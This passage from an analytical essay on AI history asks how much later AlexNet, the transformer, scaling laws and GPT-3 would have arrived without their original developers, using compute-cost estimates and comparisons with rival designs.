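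Sutskever was unusually well placed to judge, because he had the idea of using ImageNet and knew how hard the work was and who else might have done it. His explanation also fits the fall in the price of computing, which Schmidhuber estimates at about a hundredfold in the decade after 2011, or a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a run that took five or six days in 2012 would have taken about a day and a half by 2015 for the same money.

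But AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards, which many university laboratories could have afforded in 2011, so the price of computing can't have been what stopped them. They lacked either Krizhevsky's skill or Sutskever's conviction that a bigger network would work. Cheaper computing makes up for missing skill fairly directly, but it makes up for missing conviction only by making it less expensive to try something one doesn't expect to work. In the same interview, Sutskever called the discovery that a big network trained with backpropagation can do many things "a giant conceptual breakthrough", because people had missed it for so long. That is hard to reconcile with a delay of only a year, and he did not try to do so.

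The length of the delay also depends on whom one removes, and when. A year is plausible if Hinton and his students had only skipped the 2012 contest. Patel's version, in which Hinton and a "few other pioneers" were never born, is much more drastic. Those pioneers might well include LeCun, one of the best candidates for runner-up, who had worked with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s. The Stanford group had been speeding up deep belief networks, whose training method Hinton had helped develop. Without these people, some of the rivals who make a short delay believable would have been missing or working on something else. The Lugano group depended less on Hinton, since its networks used plain backpropagation, but its results alone had not persuaded the field. In Patel's version, Sutskever's "modest number of years" is therefore more believable than his first answer.

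### Cheaper computing as a common cause

Patel also asked whether it was odd that the data, the processors and the methods for modern AI had all arrived together. Sutskever thought it was less odd than it looked, because smaller transistors had helped cause much of it. They made computers cheap enough for people to have at home. People then connected those computers to the internet, which filled up with text and pictures. Smaller transistors also made graphics processors faster.

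A shared cause like this can produce simultaneous inventions by people with little else in common. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that a computer of 2011 was more than 60,000 times faster than one of 1991, and that a graphics card gave a further speedup of 50 to 100 times. Methods that had been too slow to use became practical for everyone within a few years. This helps explain why Stanford, Toronto, Lugano and Google all had large networks running between 2009 and 2012.

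Because the price of computing falls over time, a runner-up's delay also depends partly on its budget. Suppose a result needs a fixed amount of computing and the price falls by a factor of 1.6 a year. A group with half the leader's budget can afford the result about a year and a half later, and a group with a tenth of the budget about five years later. This hardly mattered in 2012, because the leader had spent so little. It would matter much more for a result that only one or two organisations could pay for.

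Several multiples with the same cause are also weaker evidence than they seem. If cheap computing explains why deep networks for speech and for photographs both had several inventors, the two cases show that many people were ready to make these advances once computing became cheap enough. They don't separately confirm that ideas in general would arrive at about the same time without their particular inventors. If an advance had depended on an unusual idea rather than faster machines, there might have been nobody else close to making it.

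### ImageNet and video games

Smaller transistors made it possible to collect millions of photographs, but people still had to label them. Li began planning ImageNet in about 2006, when most of her colleagues were working on better algorithms and used very little data. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a mentor warned her in 2007, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." She first planned to hire students to choose and label the pictures. The ImageNet team's slides list this as the first of three attempts to launch the project and describe the workforce as "Miserable Undergrads". Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that this approach would take more than 18 years.

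Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small tasks, cut the time needed to label ImageNet's images to two years. Even then, the project nearly exhausted the laboratory's money. When Li's group presented ImageNet in 2009, the conference accepted it only as a poster.

No ready substitute for ImageNet existed in 2012. In a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient". In the original, they mentioned one other large new collection, LabelMe, but it held only hundreds of thousands of images. AlexNet had so many weights that it tended to memorise even ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs. To prevent this, the Toronto group used dropout and added shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs. A network of that size would have done worse if trained on LabelMe, though a smaller one might still have beaten the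 hand-designed systems.

Somebody else could have built a collection like ImageNet. The photographs were on the web, anyone could hire workers on Mechanical Turk, and researchers widely recognised the shortcomings of small data sets. But Li's group started early, against advice, and needed more than two years. If a rival had begun only when the need became obvious, deep learning for photographs might have arrived two to five years later, though that range is a guess. Losing the Toronto group, which gets far more of the credit, would probably have caused a shorter delay. The lack of ImageNet would have had a smaller effect on deep learning as a whole, because speech researchers already had millions of examples from a project funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency, and the big technology companies were adopting neural networks for speech before AlexNet.

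The processors had even less likely sponsors, people who played video games and wanted realistic graphics. Nvidia then chose to spend heavily on CUDA despite little demand for it. By the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70%, and downloads of CUDA declined for three years after 2009. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was thinking about customers such as weather forecasters and oil companies, not about neural networks.

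CUDA was probably easier to replace than the chips, since researchers had already trained networks on graphics processors without it. Without gaming, they might have had to wait for ordinary processors to become fast enough. At the rate ordinary processors improved between 1991 and 2011, a 50- to 100-fold improvement would have taken seven or eight years. Sutskever similarly imagined that graphics processors would have arrived five or ten years later without gaming. The wait for ordinary processors could have been longer, because single processors were reaching their limits by 2009 and makers were adding more of them to each chip instead.

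The other option was to connect many ordinary machines, as Google did. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* describes these clusters and graphics processors as the two main ways to get more computing power, each with its own engineering difficulties. A cluster of 16,000 cores could have sustained research on large networks without gaming cards, but few universities could have paid for one. The field would probably have advanced more slowly, with most of the work done at a few rich companies.

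## The transformer and its near substitutes

Most neural networks that handled language in the mid-2010s were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and so could not take full advantage of graphics processors. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, which processes all the words of a text together. Most of today's language models use it or a close relative. There is no record of another group making the same design independently, so the transformer looks like a singleton. But other groups had designs that did much of the same job, and researchers have since built more, so we can estimate what the field would have lost without the transformer.

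### How self-attention works

A recurrent network keeps a running summary of what it has read, a list of numbers called the hidden state. For each word it computes a new state from the old one:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here hₜ is the state after word t, xₜ is the word itself, and training sets the weights inside f. The most successful version was long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. Its gates control how much of the old state to keep, but information about the first word of a long passage can still be lost in any later update.

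Self-attention connects words directly. The network uses trained weights to turn each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a word, it compares that word's query with every word's key. The better the match, the more of the other word's value goes into the result.

This example uses only the words "dog", "slept" and "it" from the sentence "The dog slept because it was tired". Each word's score is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the query and that word's key. If the query for "it" is (2, 1) and the key for "dog" is (2, 0), then "dog" scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4.

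| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ √2 | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 73% | (10, 0) |
| slept | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 9% | (0, 10) |
| it | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 18% | (1, 1) |

The shares come from the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by their total. Weighting the values by these shares and adding them gives (7.5, 1.1), so the network represents "it" with numbers that come mostly from "dog". Backpropagation creates this link between the two words, without anyone programming it, by adjusting the weights until the queries and keys produce useful matches.

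Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write the whole calculation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ)V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the words, and dₖ is the length of a key, which is 2 in the example. Without the division, long keys would produce large scores, the softmax would give nearly everything to one word, and its slope would be too small for training. The transformer runs several of these calculations side by side, so that a word can draw on different words for different purposes. It also adds numbers that mark each word's position, because a weighted sum ignores word order.

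A recurrent network can't compute the state for word 1,000 until it has the state for word 999, so it needs 1,000 sequential steps however many processors are available. A self-attention layer computes every query, key and value at once, then compares the queries with the keys in one large matrix multiplication, which suits a graphics processor well. The whole text is available during training, so the network can be trained to predict every word at the same time. A mask sets the attention given to later words to zero so that the network can't copy the answer. When a transformer writes new text, it still produces one word at a time.

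The disadvantage of self-attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. For n words, each represented by d numbers, the work in a self-attention layer is proportional to n²d, and in a recurrent layer to nd². If d is 512, as in the smaller of the two transformers of 2017, a self-attention layer needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 words, but ten times as much for a document of 5,000. This growth hardly mattered for translating sentences, but it is now a major reason why people look for alternatives.

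### What other groups had

Attention was already well known before the transformer. In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added it to a translation system so that the system could draw on any part of the original sentence when producing each word of the translation. But the system still used recurrent networks to process the original and produce the translation, so training was as sequential as before. In March 2017 Zhouhan Lin and colleagues used self-attention to summarise sentences, again on top of a recurrent network.

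In 2016, Ankur Parikh and three colleagues at Google built a model without recurrence that used attention to match the words of two sentences and judge whether one followed from the other. It classified pairs of sentences and could not write text. One of the four was Jakob Uszkoreit, who went on to propose the transformer, so this model was an earlier stage of the same work rather than a rival to it.

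The transformer's nearest rival was ConvS2S, a translation system that Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published on 8 May 2017, five weeks before the transformer paper appeared. It slid convolutional filters along a sentence, as AlexNet did across a photograph, so it could train on all the words in parallel. It also used attention to connect the translation to the original, and marked the position of each word. But it had no self-attention within a sentence. Each filter covered only a few neighbouring words, so the further apart two words were, the more layers it took to connect them.

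Vaswani and colleagues compared the systems on two standard tests. The scores in this table measure overlap with human translations, so higher is better. Training compute is in units of 10^18 operations.

| System | German score | German compute | French score | French compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 23 | 39.9 | 140 |
| Facebook's ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 | 40.5 | 150 |
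| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

For German, the smaller transformer beat Facebook's system by two points with about a third of the compute. For French, the larger transformer won by 1.3 points with less than a sixth of the compute. These savings are substantial, but the world would still have had good machine translation with only Facebook's system. The translations would have been a little worse, and training would have taken several times as much compute.

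Schmidhuber has claimed a much earlier precedent, his "fast-weight" networks of 1991. In these, one network quickly changes the weights of another and so uses them as a memory. In its simplest form, the network stores a value v under a key k by adding their product to a table of numbers S, and reads the table with a query q:

S ← S + vkᵀ, then y = Sq

This is self-attention without the softmax, as Schmidhuber and two colleagues pointed out in 2021. If the keys are orthogonal and of length 1, a query equal to one of them returns exactly the value stored there. But S has a fixed size, and once there are more keys than it has room for, each query also returns parts of other values. The 1991 design also lacked the rest of the transformer, and computers of the time could not have trained it on large amounts of text. Like Lilienfeld's transistor patent, it came long before anyone could build a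 useful version.

### How soon someone else might have found it

Uszkoreit is modest about the paper's importance. In an interview with *Ars Technica*, part of which appears in *While Google Slept* (2024), he described it as one of a long series of works and said that "many others were working on this, too". His remark is about how soon someone else would have found the design, though he gave no estimate. At a panel that Nvidia held for the authors, Noam Shazeer, another of the eight, talked about managing without the transformer. He compared recurrent networks to steam engines and the transformer to internal combustion. "We could have done the industrial revolution on the steam engine," he said, "but it would just have been a pain." He didn't estimate how much harder it would have been.

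The team's recollections make the transformer sound less inevitable. Uszkoreit wanted to take the 2016 work much further, but his collaborators preferred to use it in Google's products, so he had to recruit new ones. Their early transformers did only about as well as LSTM systems. Then Shazeer overheard colleagues discussing the project, joined it, and rewrote the code himself, after which the results improved sharply. A rival group with the same idea might well have stopped after only matching existing methods. That would have made a respectable paper, but it would have given researchers little reason to abandon recurrent networks.

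On the other hand, some of the discovery came from routine experiments. Llion Jones told the Nvidia panel that the team had started removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and to their surprise it got better. Facebook's researchers could have run a similar test on their own system by replacing its convolutions with self-attention. They had the hardware, the data and a strong motive to beat Google at translation. A reasonable guess is that they or somebody else would have arrived at something very close to the transformer in one to two years.

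### The cost of staying with recurrent networks

If nobody had found the transformer, researchers could have kept using LSTMs with more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much more they would have needed. They trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes on the same kind of web text and compared the compute each needed to reach a given loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word.

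For both designs, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of the compute C. If it falls in proportion to C^(−α) for LSTMs and C^(−β) for transformers, the ratio between the compute they need for the same result grows in proportion to

C^(β/α − 1)

where C is the transformer's compute. If α and β were equal, the transformer would save the same proportion at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that β was larger, so the saving grows as models do. At a fairly easy target the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and at a harder one 29 times. They put the ratio at about 77 for the amounts of compute in use in 2017. Extrapolating to 2023, they arrived at 352, even for a transformer without any of the improvements made since 2017.

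The 352 figure needs a lot of caution. Their largest models had fewer than 30 million weights, about half as many as AlexNet, and they extrapolated to training budgets many thousands of times larger. A small error in either exponent would change the answer considerably. They also used a plain single-layer LSTM, because one layer beat two at both the smallest and largest sizes they tried, but they found very little earlier work on how to enlarge LSTMs well. Researchers took years to learn how to do that for transformers, and similar effort on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The ratio for 2017 is more secure because it is close to a previous estimate of 60, though another study put the saving at 20 to 50 times.

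Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation whose savings grow with scale can look modest in small experiments. This also affects how easily a rival could have recognised a good design. A university group that tried self-attention on a small model might have seen a useful but unremarkable gain and moved on. A company training large translation systems was much more likely to notice the design's value.

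### Recurrent networks since the transformer

The LSTM's main handicap was that it could not train in parallel, and this turns out to be avoidable. Suppose that the new state depends on the old one only by multiplication and addition:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

Two steps then combine into one step of the same form, since h₂ = a₂a₁h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂). A computer can combine all the neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on, so a text of 1,024 words takes 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. State-space models such as Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, rely on this method. Most LSTMs don't fit the formula, because the old state also passes through a nonlinear function such as the sigmoid.

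xLSTM, a redesign by Hochreiter and colleagues, includes a version that can train in parallel. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared it with transformers in 672 training runs, using models of 80 million to 7 billion weights. xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute across the whole range. Recurrent layers are cheaper than self-attention on long texts, which leaves more of the budget for a bigger model. Hochreiter is one of the authors and several of them work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM, so they are hardly neutral. Their transformer also followed the design of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, and was not the most efficient available by 2025.

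*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Apple, keeps more of the original LSTM. It treats the states for all the words as unknowns in one large set of equations. The computer guesses every state, then repeatedly corrects all the guesses together. Each correction has the multiply-and-add form, so the computer can use the pairing method. Three rounds of correction were enough, and this approach was up to 665 times faster than working through the words in order. The researchers used it to train models of about 7 billion weights and compared their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between.

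| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 8.62 |
| Adapted LSTM | 9.16 |
| Adapted GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 9.55 |

The transformer came last, although it did better than the adapted LSTM on some tests of reasoning about everyday situations. In a separate test with single-layer models, the adapted LSTM learned to tell whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, while the transformer did little better than guessing.

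These results differ from those of Gundlach and colleagues because the two groups tested very different recurrent networks. A 2017-style LSTM falls further behind the transformer as it grows, while a redesigned one can keep up, at least to 7 billion weights. So the large penalty comes from particular features of the old design, not from recurrence itself.

Recurrent networks still have trouble with recall because, like the fast-weight networks of 1991, they have to fit everything into a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier word. Hybrid models therefore use mostly recurrent layers and a few attention layers. In *Olmo Hybrid*, an unusually careful comparison, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) took Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, and replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones.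 They left the rest of the design and training much the same. The hybrid matched the original's score on a broad test of knowledge after 49% less training text. On a test of finding information in very long documents, the hybrid scored 85 and the original 71.

Its recurrent layers descend from Schmidhuber's idea. They store values under keys in a fixed-size table, but also erase some of the old contents, which reduces the interference. For a text of 32,000 words or parts of words, each layer needs about 1 megabyte of memory, compared with 128 megabytes for a common type of attention layer.

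Hybrid models rely on their few attention layers for retrieval. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes models with as few as one ordinary attention layer in eight, which reached a lower loss than pure transformers for the same compute, but models with no such layers were worse at retrieval. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the recurrent layers in a hybrid help to build the query, and the attention layers look up the answer. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes several leading open models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K3, that are now hybrids with a minority of full attention layers. The attention-free models it lists, such as Mamba, all have fewer than 15 billion weights. Such models might fail at larger sizes, or few organisations might want to risk an expensive training run on an unfamiliar design when the transformer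 already works.

None of these alternatives shows what people would have built if the transformer had never existed, because their designers had studied it closely. xLSTM alternates recurrent layers with ordinary ones, in the same arrangement as a transformer. Danieli and colleagues started from a transformer and replaced its attention layers. The designers also all knew that training a language model with billions of weights was worthwhile, which nobody knew in 2017.

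Hindsight is only part of the explanation. Merrill and colleagues trace the use of multiply-and-add recurrence for parallel training to a paper that James Bradbury and colleagues published in November 2016, seven months before the transformer. The pairing method dates from the 1980s. Without the transformer, many of the people who spent the following years improving it would presumably have worked on recurrent and convolutional networks instead. The comparison with a plain LSTM leaves out the progress they would have made.

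### From extra cost to delay

We can convert the extra cost of a substitute into time. If it needs k times as much compute for the same result, and the compute available grows by a factor of g each year, it falls behind by

log k / log g

years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. The last column of this table instead assumes that spending stays the same and compute gets cheaper at the rate Schmidhuber's figures imply, a factor of 1.6 a year.

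| Extra compute needed | Delay if compute grows 4.1-fold a year | Delay if only prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 months | 2.3 years |
| 10 times | 1.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 77 times | 3.1 years | 9.2 years |
| 352 times | 4.2 years | 12.5 years |

The bottom row is close to a worst case, in which researchers kept using the 2017 LSTM for six years without improving it. The top row is roughly the penalty for Facebook's system in German translation. For large language models, I expect the true penalty would have been 3 to 10 times by about 2020, after a few years of work on convolutions, parallel recurrence and attention, but there is no direct evidence for that range. The faster growth rate is also uncertain, because companies increased their spending partly in response to how well transformers worked.

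Rediscovery limits the delay. If another group had found the transformer after two years, nobody would have needed to accept the LSTM's growing disadvantage in 2023. The delay is therefore roughly the wait for someone else to find the same design or the time lost by using the best available substitute, whichever is shorter. For the transformer, both seem to be about one or two years.

A historian counting discoverers would record the transformer as a singleton, and the design may well have been unique. But Facebook had a system that did the same job less efficiently before the transformer was public, so the lack of a second discoverer doesn't show that the field needed the transformer. How much later subsequent advances would have come without it depends on how much more compute the substitute would have required and how long people would have had to use it. The extra compute also depends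 on the size of the model. At the smallest scales that Gundlach and colleagues tested, even the old LSTM needed only about eight times as much compute as the transformer, so the loss would have fallen mainly on the organisations training the largest models.

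## Scaling laws and GPT-3

The transformer saves the most compute in very large models, but in 2017 nobody had shown that very large language models were worth building. Scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a neural network improves as its size, training data or compute grows, gave people a reason to try. Three groups published them between 2017 and 2020. One of these groups, at OpenAI, also built GPT-3, a language model ten times as large as any comparable one. OpenAI announced it in May 2020, and almost a year passed before anyone else announced a model of that size. Scaling laws were more or less a multiple discovery, but nobody else is known to have decided independently to spend millions of dollars acting on them.

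### How a scaling law works

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that really came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a transformer with N weights, given plenty of text and training time, reaches a loss of about

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights. Dividing the formula's constant, 88 trillion, by that number gives about 58,700, and raising the result to the power 0.076 gives a predicted loss of 2.30. For GPT-3's 175 billion weights, the same steps give 503 and a loss of 1.60. Since e^2.30 is about 10 and e^1.60 is about 5, GPT-2's uncertainty about the next token should be equivalent to a choice among 10 equally likely tokens, and GPT-3's to a choice among 5. OpenAI stopped training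 GPT-3 earlier than the formula assumes, so its loss was somewhat higher.

Doubling the number of weights cuts the loss by about 5% from any starting point, so halving the loss this way takes about 9,000 times as many weights.

A formula like this lets a laboratory train a series of cheap models and estimate the loss of an expensive one before paying for it. Training GPT-3 was still risky in 2020. The largest model that Kaplan and colleagues had tested was the size of GPT-2, so GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than any model they had measured, and the curve might have flattened before reaching that size. Ability is also hard to predict from loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide abrupt changes in ability, so OpenAI could predict GPT-3's loss fairly well but not whether people would find the model useful.

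### Three versions of the regularity

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published first. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), they trained networks on larger and larger portions of the same data and searched for the best network size at each step. They did this for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using about 50 years of GPU time. In every case the error fell as a power of the amount of data. For models that predict words, the exponent was about −0.066, so doubling the text cut the loss by 4% to 5%. Two different recurrent designs had almost the same exponent, which suggested that a better design lowers the whole curve without making it steeper.

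Hestness and colleagues also wrote that better model designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany", and they recommended collecting data and adding compute as a lower-risk complement. An organisation could use their curves to work out how much compute a given accuracy would take. The argument for spending on scale was therefore in print more than two years before GPT-3.

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put data and network size into one formula. Leaving out a correction for very small networks, it is

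error = an^−α + bm^−β + c

where n is the amount of data, m is the number of weights, c is an error that no amount of either can remove, and experiments supply the other constants. If someone enlarges only the network, the data term stays where it is and progress eventually stops. Using small runs alone, they predicted the error of networks with 16 times as many weights and 8 times as much data, and were off by less than 5% on average. Their largest language model had only 41 million weights.

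Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more text. They concluded that the best network size grows as the 0.73 power of compute, so a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its network about 5.4 times as large and use about 1.9 times as much text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of models as large as GPT-3 to this rule.

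| | Hestness and colleagues | Rosenfeld and colleagues | Kaplan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2017 | September 2019 | January 2020 |
| Language models tested | Recurrent | Recurrent and transformer | Mainly transformers |
| Other tasks | Translation, images, speech | Images | None |
| Error predicted from | Data | Data and size | Data, size and compute |

The three discoveries were only partly independent, since both later groups cite the Baidu paper. Kaplan and colleagues called it perhaps the closest work to their own, and said they had finished their study before a paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues appeared. The two later groups therefore look independent of each other, and their papers came out about four months apart. Dario Amodei also linked Baidu and OpenAI. He was the lead author of a 2016 Baidu speech-recognition paper that had already found a power law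 in the amount of data, and he later guided the OpenAI study. Without Kaplan and colleagues, the field would still have known that bigger networks improve predictably, but it would have lacked their rule for allocating compute.

That rule turned out to be wrong. Hestness and colleagues had found that ten times as much text calls for a language model about five times as large. Kaplan and colleagues found nearly the reverse, that a network ten times as large needs only five or six times as much text, so they favoured very large networks. In 2022 DeepMind tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many weights as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and was trained on about four times as much text. The two models took roughly the same compute to train, according to figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and Chinchilla performed better.

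Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) estimates that following DeepMind's rule would have cut the compute needed for a model as good as GPT-3 to about a third. So one group's mistaken estimate did much to make GPT-3 a huge network trained on relatively little text. A laboratory that had trusted Baidu's figures might have built a smaller, cheaper model that worked as well.

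### GPT-3 and the models that followed

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. It had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Each weight takes about six operations per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so the total was about

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ operations

GPT-3 could often do a task it had never been specifically trained for when its input included a few worked examples. On one set of trivia questions, it got 64% right without examples and 71% with them. Larger models usually gained more from the examples than smaller ones.

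Other companies had been enlarging their models too, though none had jumped straight to ten times the previous record. Brown and colleagues list the steps since 2018: 100 million weights (OpenAI), 300 million (Google), 1.5 billion (OpenAI), 8 billion (Nvidia), 11 billion (Google) and 17 billion (Microsoft, in February 2020).

The models of similar size that came next were these:

| Model | Maker | Announced | Weights (billions) |
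|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory, China | April 2021 | 200 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 204 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 178 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 |

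Size can mislead. PanGu-α had more weights than GPT-3 but far less training, and Cottier doesn't count it as an equivalent.

All of these makers could read the GPT-3 paper before they announced anything, and most had time to start from scratch after reading it, so none of them is an independent discoverer under the strict definition. The hardest case to classify is Gopher, which DeepMind trained in November and December 2020 and kept private for a year. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues had begun enlarging language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind had therefore started before GPT-3 was public, but soon after hiring someone who knew how seriously OpenAI took scale.

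In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and elsewhere met to discuss GPT-3. Some suggested that the developers of such models might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*). Whether they were right depends on which dates one compares. Cottier counts seven months from GPT-3's publication to the end of training for Gopher, a better model. If OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, as he thinks it probably did, Gopher's training ended 14 months after GPT-3's. The two papers were about 18 months apart. Meta, the first to copy GPT-3 deliberately and succeed, took 23 months.

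### What held the followers back

Cottier studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3, using published papers, his own cost estimates and conversations with people who had worked on such models. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if it used all its weights on every token, learned by predicting text, and took at least 10²³ operations to train. He asked whether each model's developers had downloaded a published model, copied an existing one, made a small change to a known method, or discovered the same thing independently. He found nine GPT-3-like models, besides the original, that came before Meta's copy, and attributed them all to small changes to known methods. He did not think independent discovery had played a significant part.

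The main obstacle for most organisations was the cost of compute, followed by a shortage of engineers who knew how to train models of this size. This table gives Cottier's best guesses for GPT-3 and for Meta's copy.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including failed and trial runs | $49 million | $6 million |
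| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The first total is very uncertain, with a range of $15 million to $130 million. Cost was a barrier for EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that set out to copy GPT-3. A cloud company lent it processors for free, but there were too few of them, and it ended up with a model of 20 billion weights. Several of the later teams had an easier time because of free software, especially Megatron-LM, which Nvidia had released in 2019 for training large transformers.

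Cottier thinks publicity about GPT-3 helped its imitators more than free software or donated compute did. DeepMind and Google, the two organisations that mattered most for timing, already had the processors, data and engineers, but he thinks they lacked the insight that such models would be so useful and that the benefits of scale were so predictable. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told him that somebody would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale. She couldn't guess when, because Google had the resources but might not have made it a priority.

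### Who would have paid

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made the case for contingency within months of GPT-3's release. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), he argued that competitors could copy GPT-3 fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions". By his account, DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, finding the right algorithm for each part of the brain, and would pay to scale up only a method that clearly worked. He thought Google's other AI researchers cared more about products, and that they had built very large translation networks mostly because they expected to use them.

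OpenAI had less money and fewer staff than DeepMind, so it had little hope of winning by the same approach. It therefore had more reason than its rivals to bet on an idea they disliked. To raise the money, it set up a for-profit company under its nonprofit that could take investment. Funding the idea was a separate achievement from having it, since Baidu published the argument for scale in 2017 but did not build a model like GPT-3.

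Branwen was an outsider who judged these companies by their publications and by what researchers posted on Twitter, and he was partly wrong about DeepMind. In late October 2020 he noted that nobody had announced a comparable model larger than Microsoft's, and took this as a sign that the others still did not believe in scaling. DeepMind began training Gopher within weeks. He had also thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, but in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, two years after GPT-3, he wrote that several had built their own versions and that many researchers now called the result obvious. Rivals changed their minds much more easily than he had expected, but they did so after GPT-3, so their later enthusiasm is poor evidence that they would have acted without it.

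Barnett and colleagues argue the opposite, estimating that enough compute to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained the model. They infer the date from Nvidia's revenue, presumably as a guide to how many processors it had sold, but don't show the calculation. Processors spread among thousands of customers also can't be used for one training run until somebody gathers enough of them and pays for the electricity.

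A bigger difficulty is that the availability of compute sets only the earliest date a model could have arrived. OpenAI was first and took two years, which does not show how long the next organisation would have taken.

GPT-3 shows that the compute for a model can be available well before anyone trains it. In 2017, the year of the transformer, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Branwen cites an OpenAI estimate that it took about half as much compute as GPT-3. In January 2020 Google described Meena, an unreleased chatbot that had taken about a third as much as GPT-3. Cottier estimates that a third would have been enough to match GPT-3 with a better balance of network size and text. Each company had therefore already used roughly enough compute for a model as good as GPT-3, but DeepMind used it on Go and Google used it on a model with only 2.6 billion weights.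 DeepMind also lacked the necessary experience with language models in 2017, but a shortage of compute was not what stopped either company in early 2020.

The argument from compute is stronger over a longer period because, as with AlexNet, falling prices partly make up for a lack of conviction. Meta's final run cost about a seventh of OpenAI's, partly because its processors were up to six times as efficient. If the cost had kept falling at that rate, the same run would have cost about $250,000 by 2024. Part of the saving came from methods and software that other people published after GPT-3, so the price would have fallen more slowly without GPT-3. Even so, someone would very probably have tried within about four years.

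Barnett and colleagues also chose a model, GPT-4, that favours their view. By 2022 the other large companies were already convinced of the value of scaling because of GPT-3. Google trained PaLM with about eight times GPT-3's compute and announced it almost a year before OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 clearly had a runner-up, largely because OpenAI had built GPT-3 in 2020.

### How long the wait might have been

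OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for some months, partly out of concern about speeding up progress towards AGI. A senior member of the company later told another researcher how stressful the wait had been, because somebody else might have published first. As with the hurrying scientists Merton described, the worry could have been reasonable even if no rival was close.

*Drivers of large language model diffusion*, one part of Cottier's study, combines three methods to estimate how much earlier GPT-3 came than people in the field would have expected.

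| Method | How early GPT-3 was | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the average growth in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
| The same, allowing for models with ten times the average compute | 2 months | 50% |
| A comment from one researcher who had trained large models | 12 months | 20% |

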